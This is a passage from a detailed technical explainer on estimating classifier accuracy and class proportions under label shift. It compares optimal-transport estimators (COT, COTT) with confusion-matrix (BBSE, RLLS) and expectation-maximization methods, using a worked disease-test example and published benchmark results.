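This agreement does not hold in other populations. At the clinic where 2% of patients are sick, COT estimates an error of 0.112, while the true error is 0.028 and average confidence gives 0.049. For the test that is right for 90% of both groups, average confidence was exact whatever the share of sick patients, but when that share falls from half to 10%, COT estimates an error of 0.356 instead of 0.10. COT would be wrong even for a perfect, fully confident test. At the outbreak clinic, such a test would find that half the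 patients are sick, and COT would estimate an error of 0.40. BBSE would estimate from the same results that the share of sick patients had risen.

Using the correct proportions does not fix this and raises the clinic estimate to 0.275. The matching itself is quite good, treating 19% of patients as missed cases and none as false positives, against a true 20% and 1%. The estimate is too high because of the costs. A result that the plan treats as correct should cost nothing, but it still costs 0.231 if positive and 0.043 if negative, and together these costs add 0.093 to the estimate. They already reflect the chance that any given result is wrong. Relabelling then adds a further cost for wrong results, so COT partly counts the same mistakes twice. When a network is badly overconfident, the first cost is too small and the second makes up for it, which may explain why COT does so well on corrupted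 images.

COTT has a different problem with this test. On the source, 90% of the costs are 0.043, 7.8% are 0.231 and 2.2% are 0.957. No threshold gives the true error of 5.8%. The closest estimate is 2.2%, which any threshold between 0.231 and 0.957 gives. At the clinic, using the source proportions, the surplus positives cost 0.769 each, so COTT estimates an error of 21% if the threshold is below 0.769 and zero if it is above. The estimate will not jump so abruptly for a network with a continuous range of confidences, but it still depends on where the costs of the relabelled inputs fall relative to the threshold.

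### Results where the proportions stay fixed

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* tested both estimators on eleven datasets. It used two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, for images and a small language model, DistilBERT, for text. It calibrated every network with temperature scaling and averaged the results over three training runs.

The shifts included 19 types of image corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. In the "new subpopulation" tests, the target contained different varieties of each class. For example, a network might be trained on golden retrievers as examples of dogs and then tested on huskies. Other targets came from new collections of images or from WILDS, a set of benchmarks built from real changes such as a move between hospitals. The table gives each estimator's mean absolute error in percentage points. The column for thresholded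 confidence shows the better of two versions.

| Target | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, new collection | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, new collections and sketches | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
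| Entity-30, new subpopulations | 27.6 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tumour images (WILDS) | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Cell microscopy (WILDS) | 5.2 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT beats average confidence in every row, by a factor of three to five on the corrupted images. On new subpopulations it halves the error, but thresholded confidence does better still, and only COTT beats both. (The full results include two more datasets with new subpopulations, Entity-13 and Living-17. Their rows are identical for seven of the eight estimators, so one was probably copied by mistake.)

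In the first seven rows, the source and target have the same class proportions by design. The large gains all come from tests in which COT's central assumption is true. On the four WILDS datasets, where class proportions also differ, no estimator is consistently best.

Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) tested COT on eleven image datasets with several training methods. For networks trained without a procedure to make source and target look alike, COT's mean absolute error was 6.9 points, against 10.6 for average confidence and 6.7 for thresholded confidence. COT underestimated the true error in 74% of cases, compared with 88% for average confidence. The paper's appendix gives the transport cost as half the Euclidean distance, which would make every error estimate at least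 29% lower than under the original definition. If the experiments used that formula, they make COT look more optimistic than it is.

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve estimators by how closely their scores tracked true accuracy across many targets, using R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line. COT scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on corrupted images. It fell to 0.86 on PACS, where a network trained on some styles of picture is tested on another, such as sketches. Average confidence fell to 0.44 there, and only the paper's own method did better than COT. A high R² alone does not make an accuracy estimate usable, because an estimator that was always 20 points too high would still score 1.

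### Results where the proportions move

On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, COTT is off by 4.7 points and average confidence by only 1.5. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* attributes this to label shift, which leads COTT to overestimate the classifier's error. Label shift can only be part of the explanation, because COT uses the same wrong proportions and the same matching but is off by only 1.2 points.

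The threshold probably explains the difference between COT and COTT. Suppose the plan has to relabel a comment on which the classifier had a confidence of 0.55. The comment's transport cost rises from 0.45 to 0.55, which barely affects COT's average, but if the threshold is 0.5, COTT now counts the comment as a full error. Since the optimal plan relabels the least confident inputs first, many of them may lie this close to the threshold.

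An appendix to the same paper tests unequal proportions by taking the datasets with fixed proportions and drawing new target proportions at random around the original ones. COT or COTT was still the best estimator in 12 of 13 comparisons. On corrupted CIFAR-10, however, COTT's error rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, while COT's rose only from 2.2 to 2.8. This again suggests that thresholding makes the method more sensitive to wrong proportions.

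It's hard to tell how large the changes were. The appendix describes them as mild and gives their source as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with a total concentration of 50 divided among the classes. With 10 equal classes, that formula would move about 17% of the population from one class to another. With 100 classes it would move 48%, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 84%. A change that large should give COT an error of tens of points on ImageNet, but its error stayed between 3 and 4 points. The experiment probably gave each class a concentration of 50, which would move only 5 or 6% of the population. If so, it supports the claim that COT tolerates small changes, but doesn't test changes as large as the outbreak, which moves 40%.

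The theory offers little protection there. With changed proportions, the appendix can guarantee only that

COT's estimated error ≥ ½ × pseudo-label shift − distance between source and target proportions

For the outbreak clinic, the right-hand side is 0.095 − 0.40 = −0.305. An error can't be negative, so this lower bound is uninformative. The paper also gives no upper bound on the estimate. It states that overestimating the error has not been a common problem in practice, but tests with fixed proportions would seldom reveal overestimation.

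The assumed proportions can matter a lot in *label transfer*, a related task that uses optimal transport to classify unlabelled items by matching them to labelled ones. In *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026), transport plans that used the source proportions assigned too few items to rare classes and made confident mistakes, even when the classes were easy to tell apart. The excess items went mainly to classes with spare capacity, whether or not those classes were similar. On single-cell data, replacing the source proportions with the true target proportions raised macro-F1, an average that weights all classes equally, from 0.322 to 0.623. The best method that had to estimate the target proportions achieved 69% of this gain.

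### Radar at sea

The most striking results for COT's construction come from *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, published in November 2026. Its two estimators, POT and TPOT, use the same formulas as COT and COTT. The detectors are neural networks that decide whether a radar echo comes from a target, such as a ship, or is clutter from waves. Clutter changes with the weather, so a detector trained in one sea state may fail in another.

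The researchers used 71 recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China, each about a minute long, made over three days in November 2022. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70. To keep the many easy recordings from dominating the results, they grouped the tests by true error rate and gave every group equal weight. With two classes, target and clutter, average confidence was off by 32.2 percentage points, thresholded confidence by 27.1, POT by 3.8 and TPOT by 2.2. With five classes, average confidence was off by 38.3 points, POT by 9.5 and TPOT by 6.2.

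It is unclear whether the class proportions changed between recordings. The study assumes that they do "not vary substantially" and attributes the loss of performance to changes in clutter, but it does not report the proportions in any recording. The assumption is plausible because two of the four kinds of target were stationary steel buoys and a third was a simulated signal that the researchers added themselves. Only the fourth, passing cargo ships, would naturally come and go. POT's small errors also suggest that the proportions were fairly stable, though a wrong assumption can give a good estimate by luck, as it did in the disease test.

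A working radar may not have such a stable mix, since it is used to find out how many targets there are. If traffic increased and a good detector correctly reported more ships, POT would count the additional ships as errors. The study acknowledges that POT may also miss errors entirely when a detector systematically swaps classes but leaves the overall proportions unchanged. It leaves a controlled test, in which the class proportions stay fixed while the error rate rises substantially, to future work.

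## Re-estimating proportions from the confusion matrix

At the outbreak clinic, where 31% of tests are positive, COT counts the surplus positives as mistakes. A doctor who knows that the disease has spread, and has no reason to think the test works any worse, would conclude instead that most of the surplus positives are sick people, and could work out from the size of the surplus how many people are sick. BBSE does this calculation for any number of classes.

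### Why the predictions within each class stay the same

The calculation relies on the rule that q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y) under label shift, which Lipton and colleagues state as a lemma. For a formal proof, take class j and add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the classifier assigns to class i:

q(ŷ = i | y = j) = Σ q(x | y = j), over all x with f(x) = i

Under label shift, we can replace q(x | y = j) with p(x | y = j) in every term. Since the classifier is fixed, the new sum is p(ŷ = i | y = j).

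The proof doesn't require f to be accurate, or even to output a class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any mapping of the inputs, including randomized ones. The distribution of softmax outputs within each class therefore also stays the same when class proportions change.

Ziegler and Czyż (2023) point out in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* that BBSE needs only the lemma's conclusion, which can hold without label shift. Suppose a hospital's new X-ray machine prints a different border around each image, and the classifier ignores borders. The inputs within each class have changed but the predictions have not, so BBSE still works.

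### From predicted shares to true ones

Every target input belongs to some class, so the share of inputs with prediction i is a sum over the true classes j:

q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

Counting predictions on the target gives the left-hand side, and labelled source data give the rates p(ŷ = i | y = j). With k classes, that makes k equations for k unknown proportions. If μ is the list of predicted shares, C the confusion matrix of these rates and q the list of true proportions, then

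μ = C q, so q = C⁻¹ μ

For the disease test, with q as the share of sick patients, the equation for positive results is 0.31 = 0.60 q + 0.02 (1 − q), and

q = (0.31 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.5

Researchers who estimate class proportions know the two-class formula well. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) calls it "adjusted count" and presents it as a correction to simply counting the predictions, which would put the share of sick patients at 31%. González and colleagues note that the formula corrects a bias of the classifier and makes sense even when nothing has shifted. On the source, 7.8% of tests are positive, and the formula corrects this to the true 10% of people who are sick.

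According to Moreo, BBSE is a rediscovery of this method, which is usually called adjusted classify and count. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that they learned of its history only after submitting their paper. Epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966, in work comparing a screening test with a reference test. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and the use of neural networks, which reduce an image of thousands of pixels to a single predicted class.

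BBSE usually solves for the ratios w(y) = q(y)/p(y), called importance weights, and uses the joint shares p(ŷ, y) in place of the rates. For the disease test, the equations are

0.06 w(sick) + 0.018 w(healthy) = 0.31

0.04 w(sick) + 0.882 w(healthy) = 0.69

with the solution w(sick) = 5 and w(healthy) = 0.556. Multiplying by the source proportions of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.5 for each group.

A soft form of the method averages softmax outputs instead of counting predicted classes. Column j of the soft confusion matrix is the mean output over source members of class j, and the mean output over the target replaces the predicted shares. The disease test's probability of "sick" is 0.769 after a positive result and 0.043 after a negative one. Its mean is 0.479 for sick people, 0.058 for healthy people and 0.268 for the clinic's patients, so the formula gives (0.268 − 0.058)/(0.479 − 0.058), again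 0.5. The two forms must agree here because the test has only two possible outputs, but they can differ for a network. The soft form has an advantage if the network never ranks some rare class first, because that class's row in the hard matrix is then all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. The same row in the soft matrix still contains nonzero probabilities.

### From proportions to accuracy

Since label shift leaves the class-wise accuracies a(y) unchanged, the estimated proportions only have to replace the source ones as weights:

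accuracy on the target = Σ q(y) a(y)

At the clinic, this gives the true value of 0.79.

Reweighting the labelled source examples gives the same answer. Under label shift, q(x, y) = p(x|y) q(y) = p(x, y) w(y), so the target average of any quantity h(x, y) is the source average of w(y) h(x, y). Li, Han and Ma (2026) state this identity in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) apply it to a classifier's loss in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. The average loss is the error rate if the loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Among the 1,000 source people, the 60 sick and 882 healthy people with correct results count for 60 × 5 + 882 × 0.556 = 790 after reweighting.

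Substituting q = C⁻¹ μ into the weighted average turns it into a sum of predicted shares, each multiplied by a fixed score. For the disease test, the scores are 0.338 and 0.993. These are the same scores that removed the bias of average confidence for any share of sick patients, so the two methods give the same estimate.

### Why accuracy can be easier to estimate than the proportions

Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 patients and the confusion matrix is known exactly. The only uncertainty is then in the share of positive tests, which has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000) = 0.0146. Dividing by 0.58 gives a standard error of 0.025 for the share of sick patients. Accuracy depends on that share through

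accuracy = 0.98 − 0.38 q

where 0.38 is the difference between the two class-wise accuracies. The standard error of accuracy is therefore 0.38 × 0.025, or about 0.010. If the test were equally accurate for both groups, accuracy would not depend on the share of sick patients at all.

BBSE's calculated standard error is smaller than the 0.013 from labelling all 1,000 patients only because the calculation assumes that label shift holds and that the class-wise accuracies are known. If developers measured the confusion matrix on 1,000 source people, only about 100 of them would be sick, so the 60% detection rate would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

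| How well the confusion matrix is known | Standard error, share of sick | Standard error, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| From 500 sick and 500 healthy people | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| From 100 sick and 900 healthy people | 0.049 | 0.042 |

In the last row, accuracy has lost most of its advantage. An error in the detection rate affects the accuracy estimate twice, in the same direction. If developers measured 65% instead of 60%, they would estimate that 46% of the clinic's patients are sick instead of 50%, and they would also overestimate the share of sick patients that the test catches. Both errors would raise their accuracy estimate, bringing it to 0.83. More labelled examples from the class that the test handles badly would help, but more unlabelled patients would not.

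### Invertible but not calibrated

Average confidence and COT both require a calibrated classifier, but BBSE does not. Its hard form never uses the confidences, and its soft form compares average outputs with average outputs, so any systematic distortion affects both sides of the equation equally. BBSE can work even with a bad classifier. For example, a test that came back positive for 2% of the sick and 60% of the healthy would be as useful for estimating proportions as the original test.

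A test that read positive for 30% of both sick and healthy patients would be useless, because the clinic would see 30% positive tests whatever share of its patients was sick. The formula would divide by zero. With more classes, the confusion matrix must have an inverse. Garg, Wu and colleagues show that no two mixes of classes can then produce the same predicted shares.

Lipton and colleagues write that the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for those of any other class. That is true for two or three classes, but it can fail for four:

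| Predicted class | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 | True class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each class is most often predicted for its own members. Yet an equal mix of classes 1 and 2 produces 25% of each prediction, and so does an equal mix of classes 3 and 4. It is therefore worth computing the inverse rather than trusting the diagonal. (Accuracy is 0.40 for every mix, so here it can be estimated even though the proportions cannot.)

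BBSE also requires every class in the target data to occur in the source data. If a new disease appears only in the target, the confusion matrix has no column for it, and BBSE will count its patients under the source classes.

### The error bound

A matrix can have an inverse and still be nearly useless. The measure of this is its smallest singular value, σ, the smallest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can scale the length of a vector. If σ is small, two quite different sets of weights lead to almost the same predicted shares, and a little sampling noise is enough to confuse them. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target inputs and k classes, the main theorem of Lipton and colleagues states that, with high probability,

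‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimated list of weights and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. (The theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof needs the singular value.) The error shrinks as both samples grow, and it increases with the size of the true weights, which are large when a class that was rare in the source has become common.

Because σ is computed from the matrix of joint shares, even a perfect classifier's σ can be no larger than the share of the rarest source class. For the disease test, σ is 0.059. If half the source population were sick, the same test would have a σ of 0.26, and the factor 1/σ² would be about 20 times smaller. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise collecting equal numbers from every class when developers can choose what to label. They also suggest using σ to choose between classifiers, since computing it requires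 only source data.

The bound shows which quantities matter but is far too loose for planning a study. It applies only if n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which for the disease test means about 288,000 labelled people. Even then, with the constants from the proof, it allows an error as large as the weights. The direct calculation above gave a usable accuracy estimate from 1,000 labelled people.

### The experiments of 2018

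Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, using a small two-layer network. They built the target sets by resampling, so label shift held by construction.

They first tried to detect a shift. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the predicted shares change only when the class proportions do. They removed half the examples of one digit from the source, then compared the network's predictions on source and target. This comparison detected the change more often than a standard statistical test on the images themselves.

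They then estimated the weights on MNIST and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. BBSE's error fell faster as the datasets grew. Kernel mean matching could not run on more than about 8,000 examples, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, they only compared a network retrained with BBSE's weights to one trained without them, and the network retrained with the weights predicted better.

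None of these experiments used the weights to estimate the accuracy of an unchanged classifier. They support the estimates of the class proportions, but only the algebra justifies using those estimates to calculate accuracy.

### Confusable classes and negative estimates

The estimated proportions always add up to 1, but the equations don't keep each one between 0 and 1, so some can be negative. Suppose 100 patients come to the clinic where 2% are sick. About 3 tests should be positive, but in about one in six such samples, at most one will be. That is fewer than the two expected if all 100 patients were healthy, so the estimated share of sick patients is negative. With one positive test, it is −1.7%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.987, which is higher than the test's accuracy for either group.

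*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) found that negative estimates are common in practice. In its example, a classifier is right 80% of the time for each of two classes but happens to assign every input in a sample to class 1. The equations then give proportions of 4/3 and −1/3. Negative estimates can come from sampling noise or, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes, from a false label shift assumption.

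Classes that look alike make the problem much worse. Ziegler and Czyż simulated three classes with equal source proportions and target proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. The classifier labelled 96% of class 1 correctly but barely separated the other two, labelling 50% of each correctly and 48% as the other. With 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled examples, BBSE produced negative proportions.

A calculation with the exact matrix shows how sensitive the estimate is:

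| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True proportions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.776 |
| Expected predictions, out of 500 | 292 | 105 | 103 | |
| Predictions in one possible sample | 292 | 111 | 97 | |
| BBSE | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.776 |
| BBSE, clipped at zero and rescaled | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.684 |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.776 |

Moving six predictions from class 3 to class 2, a change well within sampling noise, triples the estimated proportion of class 2. That estimate has a standard error of 0.72, but the standard error of the accuracy estimate is only 0.011. Classes 2 and 3 have the same class-wise accuracy, so overall accuracy depends only on their combined share, which the classifier's predictions determine well.

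Impossible proportions, such as negative ones, can therefore still yield a good accuracy estimate, and correcting them carelessly can make that estimate worse. The usual quick fix sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Here, this lowers the estimated proportion of class 1 by 20 percentage points, although that proportion was in little doubt, and lowers the accuracy estimate by 9 points.

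But if the classifier labelled nearly all members of both classes as class 2, it would usually be right about class 2 and usually wrong about the other class. Its accuracy would then depend on the split between the two classes, which we could not determine from any amount of unlabelled data.

### Better ways to solve the equations

Sipka and colleagues look for the proportions that make the observed counts of predictions most probable, considering only proportions that are non-negative and add up to 1 (last row of the table). This avoids inverting the matrix, so it also works if the matrix has no inverse, although several sets of proportions may then fit equally well. On image datasets with many similar classes, such as plant species, their method estimated proportions better than existing methods in most cases.

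With two classes, the estimate divides by the difference between the true and false positive rates, so a small difference magnifies the noise. Moving the classifier's decision threshold can be enough to fix this. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) describes an earlier rule by George Forman, who introduced adjusted classify and count to machine learning. His rule is to make an estimate at every threshold where the difference exceeds 25 percentage points and take the median.

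Regularized learning under label shifts (RLLS), from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, limits how far the weights can move. They warn that inverting an estimated matrix can go "arbitrarily" wrong, because a small sample may produce a matrix that almost lacks an inverse. RLLS works with θ = w − 1, the departure from unchanged proportions, and chooses the θ that minimises

‖Ĉ θ − b̂‖ + Δ ‖θ‖

Here Ĉ is the estimated matrix of joint shares, b̂ is the difference between the predicted shares on target and source, and Δ sets the penalty on large values of θ. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. The error bound for θ holds for any sample size, and the number of classes no longer multiplies the term for the target sample.

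With λ = 0, RLLS makes the same assumption as COT, that the proportions have not changed. For the disease test, λ = ½ without any other penalty would put the share of sick patients at 30% and accuracy at 0.866, halfway between the source value and the correct one. This compromise is sensible when there are few target inputs, but it biases the accuracy estimate towards the source accuracy. In experiments on MNIST with 1,000 source examples, retrained networks did best with no weighting when there were very few target inputs, with an intermediate λ when there were between 10 and 500, and with full weighting when there were more than 1,000. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adapting classifiers to new populations, estimates target proportions with RLLS by default.

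These methods all return a single estimate, whereas Ziegler and Czyż compute a joint probability distribution over the target proportions and the confusion matrix, given the counts. The estimated proportions are never negative. In their three-class example, the distribution was narrow for the share of class 1 but wide for the other two shares, which showed that the counts determined only their sum. They also simulated a violation of the assumption in which the classifier's accuracy for every class differed between source and target. Differences of up to 5 points made the estimated proportions only moderately worse, both with BBSE and with their own method. An accuracy estimate is more vulnerable, because such a change also moves the true accuracy by up to 5 points.

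With many classes, each column of the matrix is estimated from too few labelled examples. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) used 5,000 labelled validation images, which is 500 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 50 for CIFAR-100. Kimura's method links similar classes, such as cars and buses, in a graph and pulls their estimates towards each other. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated proportions.

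| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.112 | 1.62 |
| RLLS | 0.072 | 0.92 |
| Graph-smoothed BBSE | 0.025 | 0.22 |

Two sets of proportions can't differ by more than 2 on this measure, so BBSE's estimate for CIFAR-100 is nearly useless. The paper reports a difference of 2.10 for EM prior estimation on CIFAR-100, which is impossible because EM always returns valid proportions. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

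Kimura did not estimate accuracy from these proportions, but the error they could cause can be bounded. If the class-wise accuracies are known, the error in overall accuracy is at most half the summed error in the proportions times the difference between the highest and lowest class-wise accuracies. If those accuracies range from 40% to 90%, the CIFAR-100 estimate could be off by up to 40 points with BBSE's proportions and up to 5.5 points with the graph-smoothed ones.

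Li, Han and Ma estimate a range for each class's weight instead of a single value. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, and keep all non-negative weights consistent with these intervals. The conditions are linear inequalities, so standard software can find the smallest and largest possible weight for each class, in under two seconds for 500 classes. In their experiments, sets of candidate labels built with BBSE's weights were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, but fell short with samples of 100 and under extreme shifts. Sets based on the whole range of weights did not fall short in these cases. On street images from Singapore and Boston, even sets built with the true weights contained the true label less than 90% of the time, probably because the inputs within each class also differed between the two cities.

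None of these remedies recovers the individual probabilities that the confusion matrix discards. The hard form treats an input with a probability of 0.51 for its predicted class the same as one with 0.99, and the soft form keeps only averages. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still ranks confusion-matrix methods as state of the art, alongside maximum-likelihood methods, which use each input's probabilities individually. Garg, Wu and colleagues found that maximum likelihood can reduce the squared error of the weights by a factor of 2 to 10, but unlike BBSE, it needs a classifier that is calibrated on the source.

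## Re-estimating proportions by expectation-maximization

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimated class proportions from the individual probabilities that BBSE discards. Their procedure needs no confusion matrix, and it gives every target input a new set of class probabilities. (Ziegler and Czyż also credit the approach to a 1976 paper by Peters and Coberly.)

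### Updating probabilities with known proportions

Suppose for the moment that the staff at the outbreak clinic know that half their patients are sick. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y for an input x in each population:

source: p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

target: q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

Under label shift, p(x|y) is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it:

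q(y|x) = p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so we don't need to know it. We can multiply each class's source probability by its weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

At the clinic, the weights are 5 for sick and 0.556 for healthy. After a positive result, multiplying the source probabilities of 0.769 and 0.231 by these weights gives 3.846 and 0.128. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.968 that the patient is sick. After a negative result, the probability that the patient is healthy falls from 0.957 to 0.710. Both new probabilities match the true shares at the clinic.

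### Finding the proportions

In reality the staff don't know the proportions. They could get them by averaging correct probabilities over the patients, but they need the proportions to correct the probabilities. Saerens and colleagues break the circle by alternating between the two steps. They start with the source proportions and repeat:

1. Update every input's class probabilities with the current proportions.
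2. Average the updated probabilities over all target inputs, and take the result as the new proportions.

This is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the true labels. On the disease test, with 31% positive results, it runs as follows:

| Round | Share of sick | Sick, given a positive | Healthy, given a negative | Average probability of the original label |
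|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.769 | 0.957 | 0.899 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.917 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.947 | 0.804 | 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.958 | 0.765 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.962 | 0.743 | 0.811 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.968 | 0.710 | 0.790 |

The first average falls well short of 0.5 because the old probabilities still reflect the old proportion of 10%. Each round removes part of that influence. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their first experiment, but five rounds here would give 0.476, with an accuracy estimate of 0.803. EM needs more rounds when the outputs contain less information about the classes, so it's safer to run it until the proportions stop changing than to fix the number of rounds in advance.

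### The likelihood, and when its maximum is unique

EM looks for the proportions that make the observed target inputs most probable. The probability of an input x is the sum of p(x|y) q(y) over the classes. Bayes' rule turns p(x|y) into p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) does not depend on q, so the logarithm of the likelihood is

constant + Σ log [ Σ (q(y)/p(y)) f_y(x) ]

with the outer sum over target inputs and the inner one over classes. Nobody has to model what an X-ray of a sick patient looks like, because the classifier's probabilities f_y(x) already carry what the likelihood needs.

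For the disease test, the average per patient is, up to a constant,

0.31 log(0.02 + 0.58 q) + 0.69 log(0.98 − 0.58 q)

where q is the share of sick patients. The maximum is where the predicted share of positives, 0.02 + 0.58 q, equals the observed 0.31. That is BBSE's equation, and with only two possible outputs the two methods agree whenever BBSE's answer lies between 0 and 1. When it doesn't, EM stops at the boundary. If 100 patients produce a single positive result, BBSE estimates that −1.7% are sick and EM estimates zero.

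Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that EM cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Saerens and colleagues had warned that this might happen, although they never saw it. Each term of the log-likelihood is the logarithm of a weighted sum of the unknown proportions, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is also a global one.

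The likelihood can still be flat at its maximum, so that different proportions fit the data equally well. For example, with the useless test that reads positive for 30% of both groups, the calibrated probability of "sick" is 0.1 after either result, so every share of sick patients makes the data equally probable. BBSE would divide by zero here, but EM returns its starting value of 10%, as if the share hadn't changed. Garg, Wu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited target data and a calibrated classifier, the maximum is unique if the soft confusion matrix has an inverse. EM is therefore still subject to BBSE's requirement, and it's worth checking the matrix even though EM never uses it.

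The likelihood can also be used to test whether the proportions have changed. If they have not, twice the gain in log-likelihood over the source proportions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes. For 1,000 patients at the clinic, the statistic is about 456, and anything above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. The test assumes label shift, so a faulty batch of medical tests could produce the same value.

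### Repairing average confidence

Saerens and colleagues used the updated probabilities to reclassify inputs. The same probabilities can also correct the estimated accuracy of the original classifier. For each target input, take the label ŷ that the classifier originally predicted, look up that label's updated probability, and average:

estimated accuracy = mean of q(ŷ|x) over the target inputs

The updated probability is the chance that the original prediction is right in the new population, so its mean is the expected accuracy. At the clinic, the mean is 0.31 × 0.968 + 0.69 × 0.710 = 0.79, which equals the true accuracy. Plain average confidence is the same calculation with the old proportions, as in the first row of the table.

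It is tempting to average the largest updated probability instead, since that is how confidence is defined. At the clinic this makes no difference, because the original label is still the more probable one after either result. But suppose 80% of patients are sick. Then 48.4% of tests are positive, and after a negative result the patient is still sick with a probability of 0.62. The largest updated probability now belongs to "sick" for everyone, and the average is

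0.484 × 0.992 + 0.516 × 0.620 = 0.80

This is the accuracy of a different classifier, one that labels every patient sick. The actual test still labels 51.6% of patients healthy, and averaging the updated probability of the label it assigns gives the correct accuracy, 0.676. The average of the maxima is never lower than this average, and for the disease test the two differ once more than 71% of patients are sick. A network with a continuous range of confidences will usually have some inputs near the boundary, so even a small shift changes some of its labels.

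The classifier that labels everyone sick has the higher overall accuracy, though it no longer identifies any healthy people. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports a milder version of this effect with images. Under extreme shifts, adapted networks were slightly more accurate overall, but their average class-wise accuracy fell significantly.

EM's proportions can also weight the class-wise accuracies, as with BBSE. With exact data, this gives 0.79, the same as the updated probabilities. The two estimates differ slightly in small samples. If one of 100 patients tests positive and EM estimates that none are sick, the updated probabilities give 0.99, because exactly one result must then be wrong. The class-wise accuracies give 0.98, the classifier's long-run accuracy on healthy people. The difference is much larger when the classifier is badly calibrated.

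### The experiments of 2002

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, 500 examples of each. They applied the networks to sets of 1,000 examples in which one class made up from 10% to 90%, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. When the true share was 10%, the EM estimate was 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the EM estimate was 85.6% and the confusion-matrix estimate was 80.9%.

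EM's estimates were closer in most conditions, but the comparison was unfair because the confusion matrix was computed from the training examples, on which a network usually does better than on new ones. The reported accuracies imply that the networks classified about 88% of one class and 90% of the other correctly, so counting predictions would have given estimates of about 17.6% and 80.4%. The confusion matrix gave nearly the same numbers, which suggests that it corrected almost nothing.

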